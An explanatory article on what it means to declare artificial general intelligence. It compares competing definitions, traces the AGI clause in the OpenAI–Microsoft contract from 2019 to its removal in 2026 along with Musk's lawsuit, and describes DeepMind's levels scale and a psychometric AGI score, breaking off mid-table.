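# Declaring artificial general intelligence and defining a "weak AGI" threshold

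## What it means to declare AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, may exceed people only at a particular task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Authors disagree about how broad an AGI's abilities must be and what level they must reach. In the 1990s only a few researchers on the edge of the field pursued AGI, as George Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). One of them, Ben Goertzel, remembers that people thought anyone who talked about real thinking machines was a nutcase. Large AI companies now pursue it openly. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in which commercial rights depended on AGI, forecasters bet on its date, and in September 2026 senior figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived, or virtually arrived, with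 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The field has no accepted test for AGI, a gap that the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) traces back well before the current models.

### Three definitions

People who argue about AGI often talk past each other, and three short definitions are enough to show how.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures AGI against the labour market, but it is hard to apply because its terms are ambiguous. Most work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and the humans could be average workers or very good ones. It is also unclear whether a system has outperformed humans if a person still has to check its output. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies much the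 same problems and rates the definition as only partly testable. OpenAI did not name a test or a judge in the Charter. The company has also varied its wording. Its undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles* (2026), by chief executive Sam Altman, repeats the mission without defining AGI.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To make this testable, they draw on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, and list ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and the storage of new long-term memories. They say they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could meet their definition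 without knowing any trade. They also deliberately exclude physical skill, whereas "economically valuable work", read plainly, includes plumbing and nursing.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle-like tests for AI, took the idea from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a known task proves little, because a developer can produce it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge without giving the program any ability to handle the next task. He proposes measuring how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize therefore objects that the Charter measures the wrong thing, though it grants that automating most valuable work is a useful goal.

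A system could draft contracts, keep accounts and write software better than the people who do these jobs now, because its developers trained it on an enormous number of examples, yet struggle with an unfamiliar card game. It would have a decent claim to be AGI under the Charter but none under ARC Prize's definition, and it would lose marks with Hendrycks and colleagues, who count adaptation to unstated rules as part of reasoning. A system that learns anything as fast as a bright eighteen-year-old, but that nobody has yet taught a trade, would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail the Charter's.

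Two people can agree on every fact about both systems and still disagree about whether either is AGI. Aguilera Briones says that a similar trio of definitions measures three different quantities, though most readers would assume they were three estimates of the same one. The same paper tests a strong version of a familiar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric and learning-based definitions, and the result under economic ones was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about how much labour the systems replace. Because one person picked the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, the exercise is fair evidence that the verdicts differ but weak evidence about which is right.

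### The four parts of a declaration

To declare AGI is to state outright, as a company or an official body, that AGI exists. A hint falls short of that, and so does a forecast or a personal opinion. For a declaration to settle anything, it needs four parts:

- a definition of AGI
- evidence that a particular system meets the definition
- someone entitled to say so
- a consequence that follows from the statement

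Most of the public argument is about the definition, but the other parts cause at least as much trouble. Even if everyone accepted the Charter's wording, they could still disagree about whether a good score on a set of office tasks is enough evidence or whether firms must actually hand the work over. The evidence also has to concern one system because, as the AGI Society points out, abilities that several AI systems show between them are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

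The developer of a system usually knows the most about it and has the most to gain from declaring it AGI. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company with a stake in the result to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The content may be sound, but outsiders still have reason to be suspicious. When assessing a declaration, it helps to know who wrote the definition, who profits if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who can change the definition afterwards.

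People most often leave out the consequence of declaring AGI, perhaps because in conversation there isn't one. A declaration under a contract does have consequences, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that two companies whose agreement depends on knowing when AGI exists need something more concrete than the Charter's sentence. The consequence should also affect how strict the definition is. A few false alarms are tolerable if the purpose is to trigger safety measures early, but not if it is to end a company's commercial rights, because a false alarm would then seriously harm one side and give the other a windfall. Aguilera Briones draws this distinction and designs for the case that needs a firm yes or no. The best definition of AGI may therefore depend on its use.

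### Asserting that AGI exists and declaring it under a rule

Anyone can say that AGI exists, but whether anything follows from saying so depends on a distinction in the philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), an attempt to classify the things people do with words.

A speaker who asserts something commits to its being the case, and the assertion is false if it doesn't match the world. What Searle calls a "declaration", such as "you're fired" or "I appoint you chairman", makes itself true when the right person says it. With few exceptions, this only works inside an institution, such as a company, a church or a court, whose rules give the speaker that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a bystander who stands in front of an ocean liner and announces a new name for it. The ship keeps its old name because the bystander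 has no power to rename it.

A referee's or umpire's call is both a factual claim and a declaration. When a baseball umpire calls a runner out, the claim can be wrong, or even a lie. But once he has made the call and any appeal has failed, the runner is out "for baseball purposes", whatever really happened at the base. Searle thinks institutions need calls like this because the argument has to stop before the next step can go ahead, whether that is the next batter's turn or a prisoner's release.

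Like an umpire's call, a declaration of AGI under a contract or a bet would make a factual claim about a machine and take effect even if that claim were wrong. It would apply only to that contract or bet. A panel that rules on a contract can make a system count as AGI under that contract, but it can't oblige a regulator, or the parties to some other bet, to agree.

A chief executive's announcement of AGI has no official force unless a rule gives it that force. Like a spectator who shouts "out" at a match, the executive may have the best view and may well be right, but has no authority to make the call. The announcement may also move share prices or alarm a government, but those effects depend on how people choose to react. The statements about Astra in September 2026 had no such rule behind them, and according to the AGI Society they came without a definition, a test or a threshold.

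Searle makes an exception for declarations about language itself, such as "I define" or "I name", which need no institution. Any company or professor can therefore define what they mean by AGI, which is one reason it has so many definitions. Whether a given system meets one of them is still a question of fact.

### Why people want a lower threshold

If a definition of full AGI demands expert ability at nearly everything, a system can't meet it until it overcomes its last disqualifying weakness. Current AI systems have uneven abilities, often called "jagged", so one system does very hard tasks well and some easy ones badly. It might do advanced mathematics for years before it can do the last simple task the definition requires, and by then much of what people wanted warning of could already have happened. Checking for expert ability at nearly everything would also take a great deal of work.

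This is why there is interest in a weaker threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines weak AGI as general-purpose AI that performs tasks at an average human level and sometimes better. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level, and learns efficiently. The distinction responds to a change in usage that Musser describes, with many people now using "AGI" to mean something superhuman. A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. On Musser's account, the first large language models were already general, even though they were barely articulate.

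Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a more basic reason to think a lower threshold is legitimate. It treats general intelligence as a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. A physically fit person can run, swim and climb, but not on the surface of Venus, and Chollet argues that human intelligence is general in the same limited way. Setting a threshold therefore requires choosing a range of tasks and then a level within it. If the threshold for full AGI is also a choice, people can choose a lower one that they can test.

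Definitions of weak AGI lower the threshold in different ways. *Keep the Future Human* lowers the required level of performance but keeps the required breadth. The best-known weak threshold in forecasting, from a question that opened on the site Metaculus in January 2020, uses four specific tests as a proxy for breadth. A system could pass all four and still be worse than an average person at a task they don't cover.

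### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus is a website where people predict events and build a record of their accuracy. Unlike respondents to an opinion poll, participants say what they think will happen, never what they would prefer. Each question has a title, background, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules that determine the outcome. Metaculus' *Question Template* also calls for a closing date and the sources that will be used to resolve the question.

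For a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gives a probability. For a question about when something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. The site then combines the answers. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, so a median of 2032 means an even chance that the event happens later or never. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%.

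Eventually an authorized resolver compares events with the criteria and resolves the question. Forecasters then receive their scores, or traders their money. This process has all four parts of a declaration on a small scale: the criteria supply the definition, the named sources supply the evidence, the resolver is the person entitled to speak, and the scores or payouts are the consequence. Like the umpire, the resolver can settle the question even while getting the facts wrong.

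Writing a good forecasting question is largely a matter of leaving the resolver little to decide. Metaculus' *Question writing* recommends a test that it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. If a clairvoyant would have to ask what the question meant, it isn't ready. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline should claim neither more nor less than the resolution criteria do.

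Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because collapse could mean civil war, the secession of a state, a default on the national debt or the end of elections. Two forecasters who expect the same future might give different answers, one saying 2060 and the other never. Metaculus suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That report rates political rights and civil liberties, and anyone should be able to look up the score once it is published.

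The replacement loses much of the original question. It fixes the year in advance, while the original asked for a date. A default might not change the score, while a slow decline in press freedom could lower it in a country that nobody would describe as collapsed. The result also still depends on human judgement, now that of the people who compile the report, and they could change their method before 2050 or stop publishing. Someone who wanted to know about collapse gets a good forecast of a related but different outcome. Specialists know this problem well, and *Improving judgments of existential risk* lists "rigor-relevance trade-offs" first among the challenges to tackle.

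Loose and strict wording have both caused problems in real forecasting questions. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the deadline at the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to tighten the terms. The same paper describes a much more tightly worded question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved as no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

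*Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term too ambiguous to forecast. A question writer who keeps the word in the criteria risks a repeat of the cultured-meat dispute, probably with far more money at stake. Replacing the word with a list of named tests avoids that dispute but risks the missile problem. Most people may think the world has AGI while the question stays open because nobody has run one of the tests.

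## The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that depended on AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have changed who could use and sell OpenAI's technology. During that time, the companies changed the criterion for AGI, then changed who would decide whether it had been met, and finally agreed that AGI would no longer affect those rights.

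### The 2019 licence

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a new "capped-profit" company beneath it, which could raise money from investors but limited what they could earn. Willison quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The term "pre-AGI" meant that the licence did not include AGI itself, which OpenAI would keep.

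The 36-page contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the Charter's test of economically valuable work, but specified "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised systems might together satisfy the Charter, but the contract required one system to do most of that work. The lawyers may not have intended this difference.

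The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also points out that a system could be good enough to qualify as AGI but have no record at work to prove it because the law or ethical worries had slowed its use.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* reports OpenAI's statement that the six directors of its nonprofit would determine when it had reached AGI, and that the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not cover such a system. On that wording, Microsoft would have had no rights to the new system but kept its rights to older ones. Willison describes a harsher clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* likewise says those rights would last only until AGI. OpenAI's own wording favours the milder reading. The practical difference might have been small,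 though, because few customers will pay much for an older model once a far better one exists.

Microsoft had no seat on the board that would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. But it could veto what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions", because it had put in 85% of the limited partners' money. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that these decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but does not list a finding of AGI among them.

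Microsoft learned how exposed it was to the decisions of OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The board could presumably have declared AGI with as little warning. But messages GeekWire found from the following days show Nadella and his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, turning down candidates for the new board, one of them with a "strong strong no". Microsoft was therefore helping to vet the people who would judge whether OpenAI had built AGI, although it formally had no say in who they were.

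### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the year Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, the companies' agreement added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, as Willison quotes it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn that amount.

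This definition makes sense as a commercial term, though it is a bizarre account of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due. That was a long way off, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had also written in a 2019 email that the cap on investors' returns was larger than 90% of public companies and so not "terribly constraining".

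Two imaginary systems show how the test would have worked.

Suppose that OpenAI builds a system that only finds promising drug molecules, and that it earns $100 billion in profit. Hardly anyone would call the system AGI, yet it would meet the profit threshold. The Information's report says "only when", which makes the profit necessary but not sufficient for a system to count as AGI under the contract. If the older definition also applied, as The Decoder reports, the drug system would not have counted, because it can do only one kind of work. The popular summary, that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as $100 billion in profit, would wrongly count it as AGI.

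Suppose that OpenAI builds a system that can do any job a person does at a desk, but decides that it is too dangerous to sell and uses it only for research, so it earns nothing. The system isn't clearly excluded, because the reported wording requires an *ability* to generate profits, but somebody would have to estimate what it would earn if OpenAI did sell it. That estimate would depend partly on competition. If three rivals had released equally good systems, prices might fall towards the cost of running them, and the expected profit could drop below $100 billion without any change in what the system could do. The estimate also depends on the period, which the reported wording doesn't specify. A product that earns $20 billion a year would reach the total in five years, but it would take fifty years at $2 billion a year.

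The $100 billion figure is therefore less objective than it looks, because it refers to the ability to make future profits rather than to past profits that accountants can add up. That ability is a matter of opinion, and the two companies had opposing incentives when judging it.

### Who gained from an early declaration

Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI could have removed its most valuable system from Microsoft's licence whenever it chose by declaring AGI. Willison recalls a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". Microsoft stood to benefit from delay, because its licence would cover each new model while OpenAI's technology remained "pre-AGI".

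Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI prematurely, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The claims may not be true, but they describe the kind of declaration Microsoft had to worry about, because programming is only one occupation and the contract's definition required AGI to be capable of most economically valuable work.

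OpenAI also had reasons for restraint. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and the clause weakened Microsoft's incentive to invest even while nobody used it, because an investor has little reason to pay to train a model if success means losing the rights to it. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI discussed removing the provision for this reason. Altman told a conference at the time that OpenAI had started with no idea how much capital it would need, and would otherwise have chosen a different structure.

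Both chief executives were meanwhile playing down AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had been dismissive in February of companies crediting themselves with an AGI milestone. The Decoder finds it ironic that they then signed another deal that depended on AGI. This seems less contradictory on Microsoft's part, because a company that considers a term too vague to be useful has good reason not to let the other party decide when it applies.

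### The expert panel of October 2025

Microsoft had a chance to change this when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement because Microsoft could veto the change, as a Microsoft executive testified in the Musk case. OpenAI (2025) outlined the resulting deal on 28 October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. A declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it.

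The rights that depended on AGI would not all have changed in the same way. In the table, IP means intellectual property, and the API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Right or restriction | Effect of AGI | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | End when the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 |
| Microsoft's rights to model and product IP | Continue, and cover models made after AGI, with safety guardrails | Through 2032 |
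| Exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights and of API sales on its Azure cloud | Ends at AGI | None given |
| Revenue share | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | None given |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work, if it uses OpenAI's IP | Apply before AGI is declared | None given |

The rights to models and products changed the most since 2019. Microsoft would have kept access to an AGI system through 2032, so OpenAI could no longer withhold its best technology simply by declaring AGI.

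Research IP meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, along with any models meant only for internal use or research. It excluded the architecture of other models, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code that runs them, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. A verified declaration would therefore have hurt Microsoft most if OpenAI kept its AGI in-house, for example to do its own AI research. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reports that Microsoft's rights to weights and architecture would end on verification, but OpenAI's published terms contradict that.

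Under the revenue share, OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz, so verification would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion it took in. After the restructuring, Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, worth around $135 billion. As a shareholder, Microsoft would have had an indirect claim on roughly 27 cents of each dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay it, leaving it about 73 cents worse off, ignoring tax. Microsoft therefore still had a financial interest in delaying verification, though its stake made that interest smaller.

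Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's IP before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The thresholds presumably capped the computing power Microsoft could use, though the companies gave no number. Because they applied only until AGI was declared, Microsoft might have welcomed an early declaration in this one respect.

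OpenAI's outline also describes the trigger in three different ways. Exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the compute thresholds apply before AGI is "declared", and the revenue share runs until the panel "verifies" it. Read literally, the outline means that if OpenAI had declared AGI but failed to persuade the panel, Microsoft would have been freed from the thresholds while the revenue share continued. It is unclear whether exclusivity would have ended when AGI was achieved, declared or verified. Outsiders had only the blog post, and the contract itself may well have been more precise.

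They also had almost nothing on the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't say who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Nor did the announcement cover:

- who would choose the members, and what made them independent
- how sure they had to be, which lawyers call the standard of proof
- whether they could test unreleased models themselves or had to rely on OpenAI's evidence
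- how long they had to decide, and whether they had to give reasons
- whether either company could appeal, and how soon OpenAI could try again after a refusal

The standard of proof could easily have decided the result, with billions of dollars a year at stake. If the panel had thought a system was 60% likely to meet the definition, it would have verified the claim under a "more likely than not" standard but rejected it under "beyond reasonable doubt".

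Under the published procedure, the panel came in "once AGI is declared by OpenAI", so it could reject a premature claim but apparently couldn't recognise an AGI that OpenAI chose not to declare. This suited Microsoft, whose main fear was a declaration that came too early. The procedure didn't address the possibility that OpenAI might keep quiet about AGI, perhaps to avoid the attention of regulators.

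The companies confirmed these arrangements again in a joint statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 February, the day it announced new investors, including Amazon. The statement was meant to reassure people that the partnership with Microsoft hadn't changed. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They didn't disclose the definition or say whether the $100 billion test was still part of it.

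### The end of the clause

These arrangements lasted another two months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

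The announcement never uses the term AGI. Willison concluded, "as far as I can tell", that the phrase about technology progress meant the end of the clause, and Field agreed in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Quartz reported that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI before working out what the two companies owed each other. Quartz is almost certainly right about the payments, but it is harder to be sure about the research IP, which the announcement doesn't mention. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that no contract now depends on the term AGI.

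The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the talks that ended the clause to a dispute that had little to do with AGI. OpenAI planned to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Under the new deal, OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider and its payments to Microsoft were capped, but it gave up the chance to end those payments early. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer had to worry about OpenAI declaring AGI. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, previously 20%.

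The companies replaced a test of intelligence with two dates and a sum of money. Neither company can gain by disputing whether a date such as 2030 has passed. The revenue share was still in effect when they made the change, so the panel had never verified AGI, and no one will now find out how it would have done so.

### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, asked a court to apply the clause while it was still in force. He sued the company in March 2024, mainly arguing that it had betrayed its founding purpose, but also that GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released a year earlier, was already AGI.

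Musk argued that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 because its licence covered only technology short of AGI, and GPT-4 was AGI. To support the claim that GPT-4 was AGI, his complaint said it was good at reasoning and better at it than the average human. The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* quotes the central passage, which calls GPT-4 "an AGI algorithm" on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but doesn't know first-hand. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* quotes the remedy Musk wanted, a "judicial determination" that GPT-4 was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence.

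The middle step of Musk's argument was weak. The Decoder objected that GPT-4 did badly on the GAIA benchmark, where reasoning was its weak point. A better objection is that the complaint used the wrong test. When the 2019 contract became public, it turned out to measure AGI by economically valuable work. GPT-4 could have reasoned better than the average person and still been unable to do most jobs, let alone do them autonomously. Musk was also asking a court to make a decision that OpenAI had reserved for its own board.

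His point about that board was more serious. OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early, but directors who relied on Microsoft's money, and whom Microsoft had helped vet, might have preferred never to declare it. The public, for whose benefit OpenAI said it was building AGI, could not make them declare it. A court was one of the few places to bring that complaint, though Freethink doubted that a judge or jury could decide whether a model met such a loosely defined threshold.

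OpenAI first responded by calling Musk's suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later and widened the claim. In a passage reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to declare the licence void because it violated OpenAI's mission. He argued that if the licence was valid, then GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and fell outside it. According to the complaint, the defendants denied both claims.

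In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This left out "most economically valuable work", the part of the definition that did most to exclude GPT-4. OpenAI was summarising its mission, not setting out a test, but the loose wording is striking because the plaintiff had accused the company of already having AGI.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Just before closing arguments, The Information observed that AGI had been present throughout the trial but had hardly been discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. She also stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

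On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, including one against Microsoft. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was plenty of evidence for the jury's answer.

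The verdict therefore supports neither side on whether GPT-4 was AGI. The trial contributed to that argument mainly by making the 2019 contract public. By then, its definition of AGI had lost most of its commercial importance because OpenAI had announced the amendment before the trial ended.

### Other agreements that may depend on AGI

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the most likely other deal to include an AGI clause. In February 2026, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* repeated the report but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

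Amazon's regulatory filings confirm part of this. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon would have to invest the remaining $35 billion after either a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted in the public version of the filing. Amazon would have five business days after a Mandatory Funding Event to buy the shares. It may also invest the money whenever it likes. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

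Altman seemed to deny that the hidden milestone was AGI, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. But his statement describes clauses like Microsoft's, which would have stopped something at AGI, whereas the reported Amazon clause would trigger a $35 billion payment. He could therefore be telling the truth even if the Amazon deal has an AGI clause. Brockman's later remark is broader and, if he meant it literally, rules out both kinds of clause. Only the milestone's definition would be conclusive, and Amazon withheld it from its public filing.

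If the milestone were AGI, OpenAI would again gain from an early declaration, this time by receiving money instead of keeping it. Amazon's interests would be harder to guess, because an investor that had to buy at an agreed price might be glad to if the AGI were real, but would want a very strict panel if it weren't.

OpenAI made an older, unusual commitment in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to prevent a race that left no time for safety. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

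That trigger is a forecast, so the promise could take effect before AGI exists, which is sensible because help with safety is most useful before a system is finished. Relying on a forecast also makes the promise easy to avoid. The Charter names nobody to estimate the probability or judge whether a rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI would assess its own competitors, and no other party could sue if it assessed them harshly. The promise also covers only a rival that gets close "before we do". If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI first, it could argue that the promise no longer applied.

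## Definitions that give AI systems a level or a score

The panel that was to verify AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft would have needed a method for deciding whether a system met a definition of AGI, but the companies never published one. Researchers have made two detailed proposals. The one from Google DeepMind assigns AI systems to levels, and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues gives them a score out of 100.

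### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and proposes a scale called Levels of AGI. The scale rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do to that standard.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
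|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
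| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes | None |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To count as Competent at translating Japanese, a system has to match the median translator rather than the median person, who knows no Japanese. A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The tasks must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. A system only has to show it can do the tasks, so a law that kept it out of the workplace would not lower its level.

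In September 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged that the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They rated the chatbots as still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on factual accuracy. A system's overall level depends on its performance at most tasks, so the chatbots were "Emerging AGI". On this scale, a kind of AGI has existed since 2023, and a company could have cited Google DeepMind in support of a declaration by leaving out the word "Emerging". A declaration that cites this scale means very little unless it names the level, because Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is the closest match for many older ideas of AGI, and they place OpenAI's Charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

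It is hard to say whether any system has reached the Competent level since. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, interpret the scale as placing systems from about 2024 at Emerging. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* described current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI, a term it uses for the Competent level. Both are informed opinions rather than test results, because Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A system that reached the Competent standard on 85% of an agreed set of tasks would be Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80%, but Emerging AGI if it were 90%.

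They say that testers should keep adding tasks until any remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is a good rule for science, but in a contract it would favor whichever side wanted to delay, because that side could always ask for another task.

The scale also has fewer grades for generality than for performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the scale classes every system as either narrow or general. A system that is Competent at 40% of cognitive tasks isn't narrow in the ordinary sense, but it also falls short of Competent on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five grades of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate successfully across most human cognitive domains.

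### Where weak AGI falls on the scale

*Keep the Future Human* defines weak AGI by the average human level, which falls somewhere between Emerging and Competent because Competent is measured against the median skilled adult. The average person and the median skilled adult perform about equally on tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as following a story, so weak AGI would be Competent at those. It would be only Emerging at specialised tasks such as translating Japanese, where the average person is far below the median skilled adult.

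*From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI", without the qualifier "weak", for roughly median human ability at most cognitive tasks, and equates this level with Competent AGI. The Metaculus definition of weak AGI, which uses four tests, has no fixed place on the scale.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their standard, the well-educated adult, into an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over about a century by looking for patterns in how people score on many different mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains worth ten points each, and published these scores for two OpenAI models:

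| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
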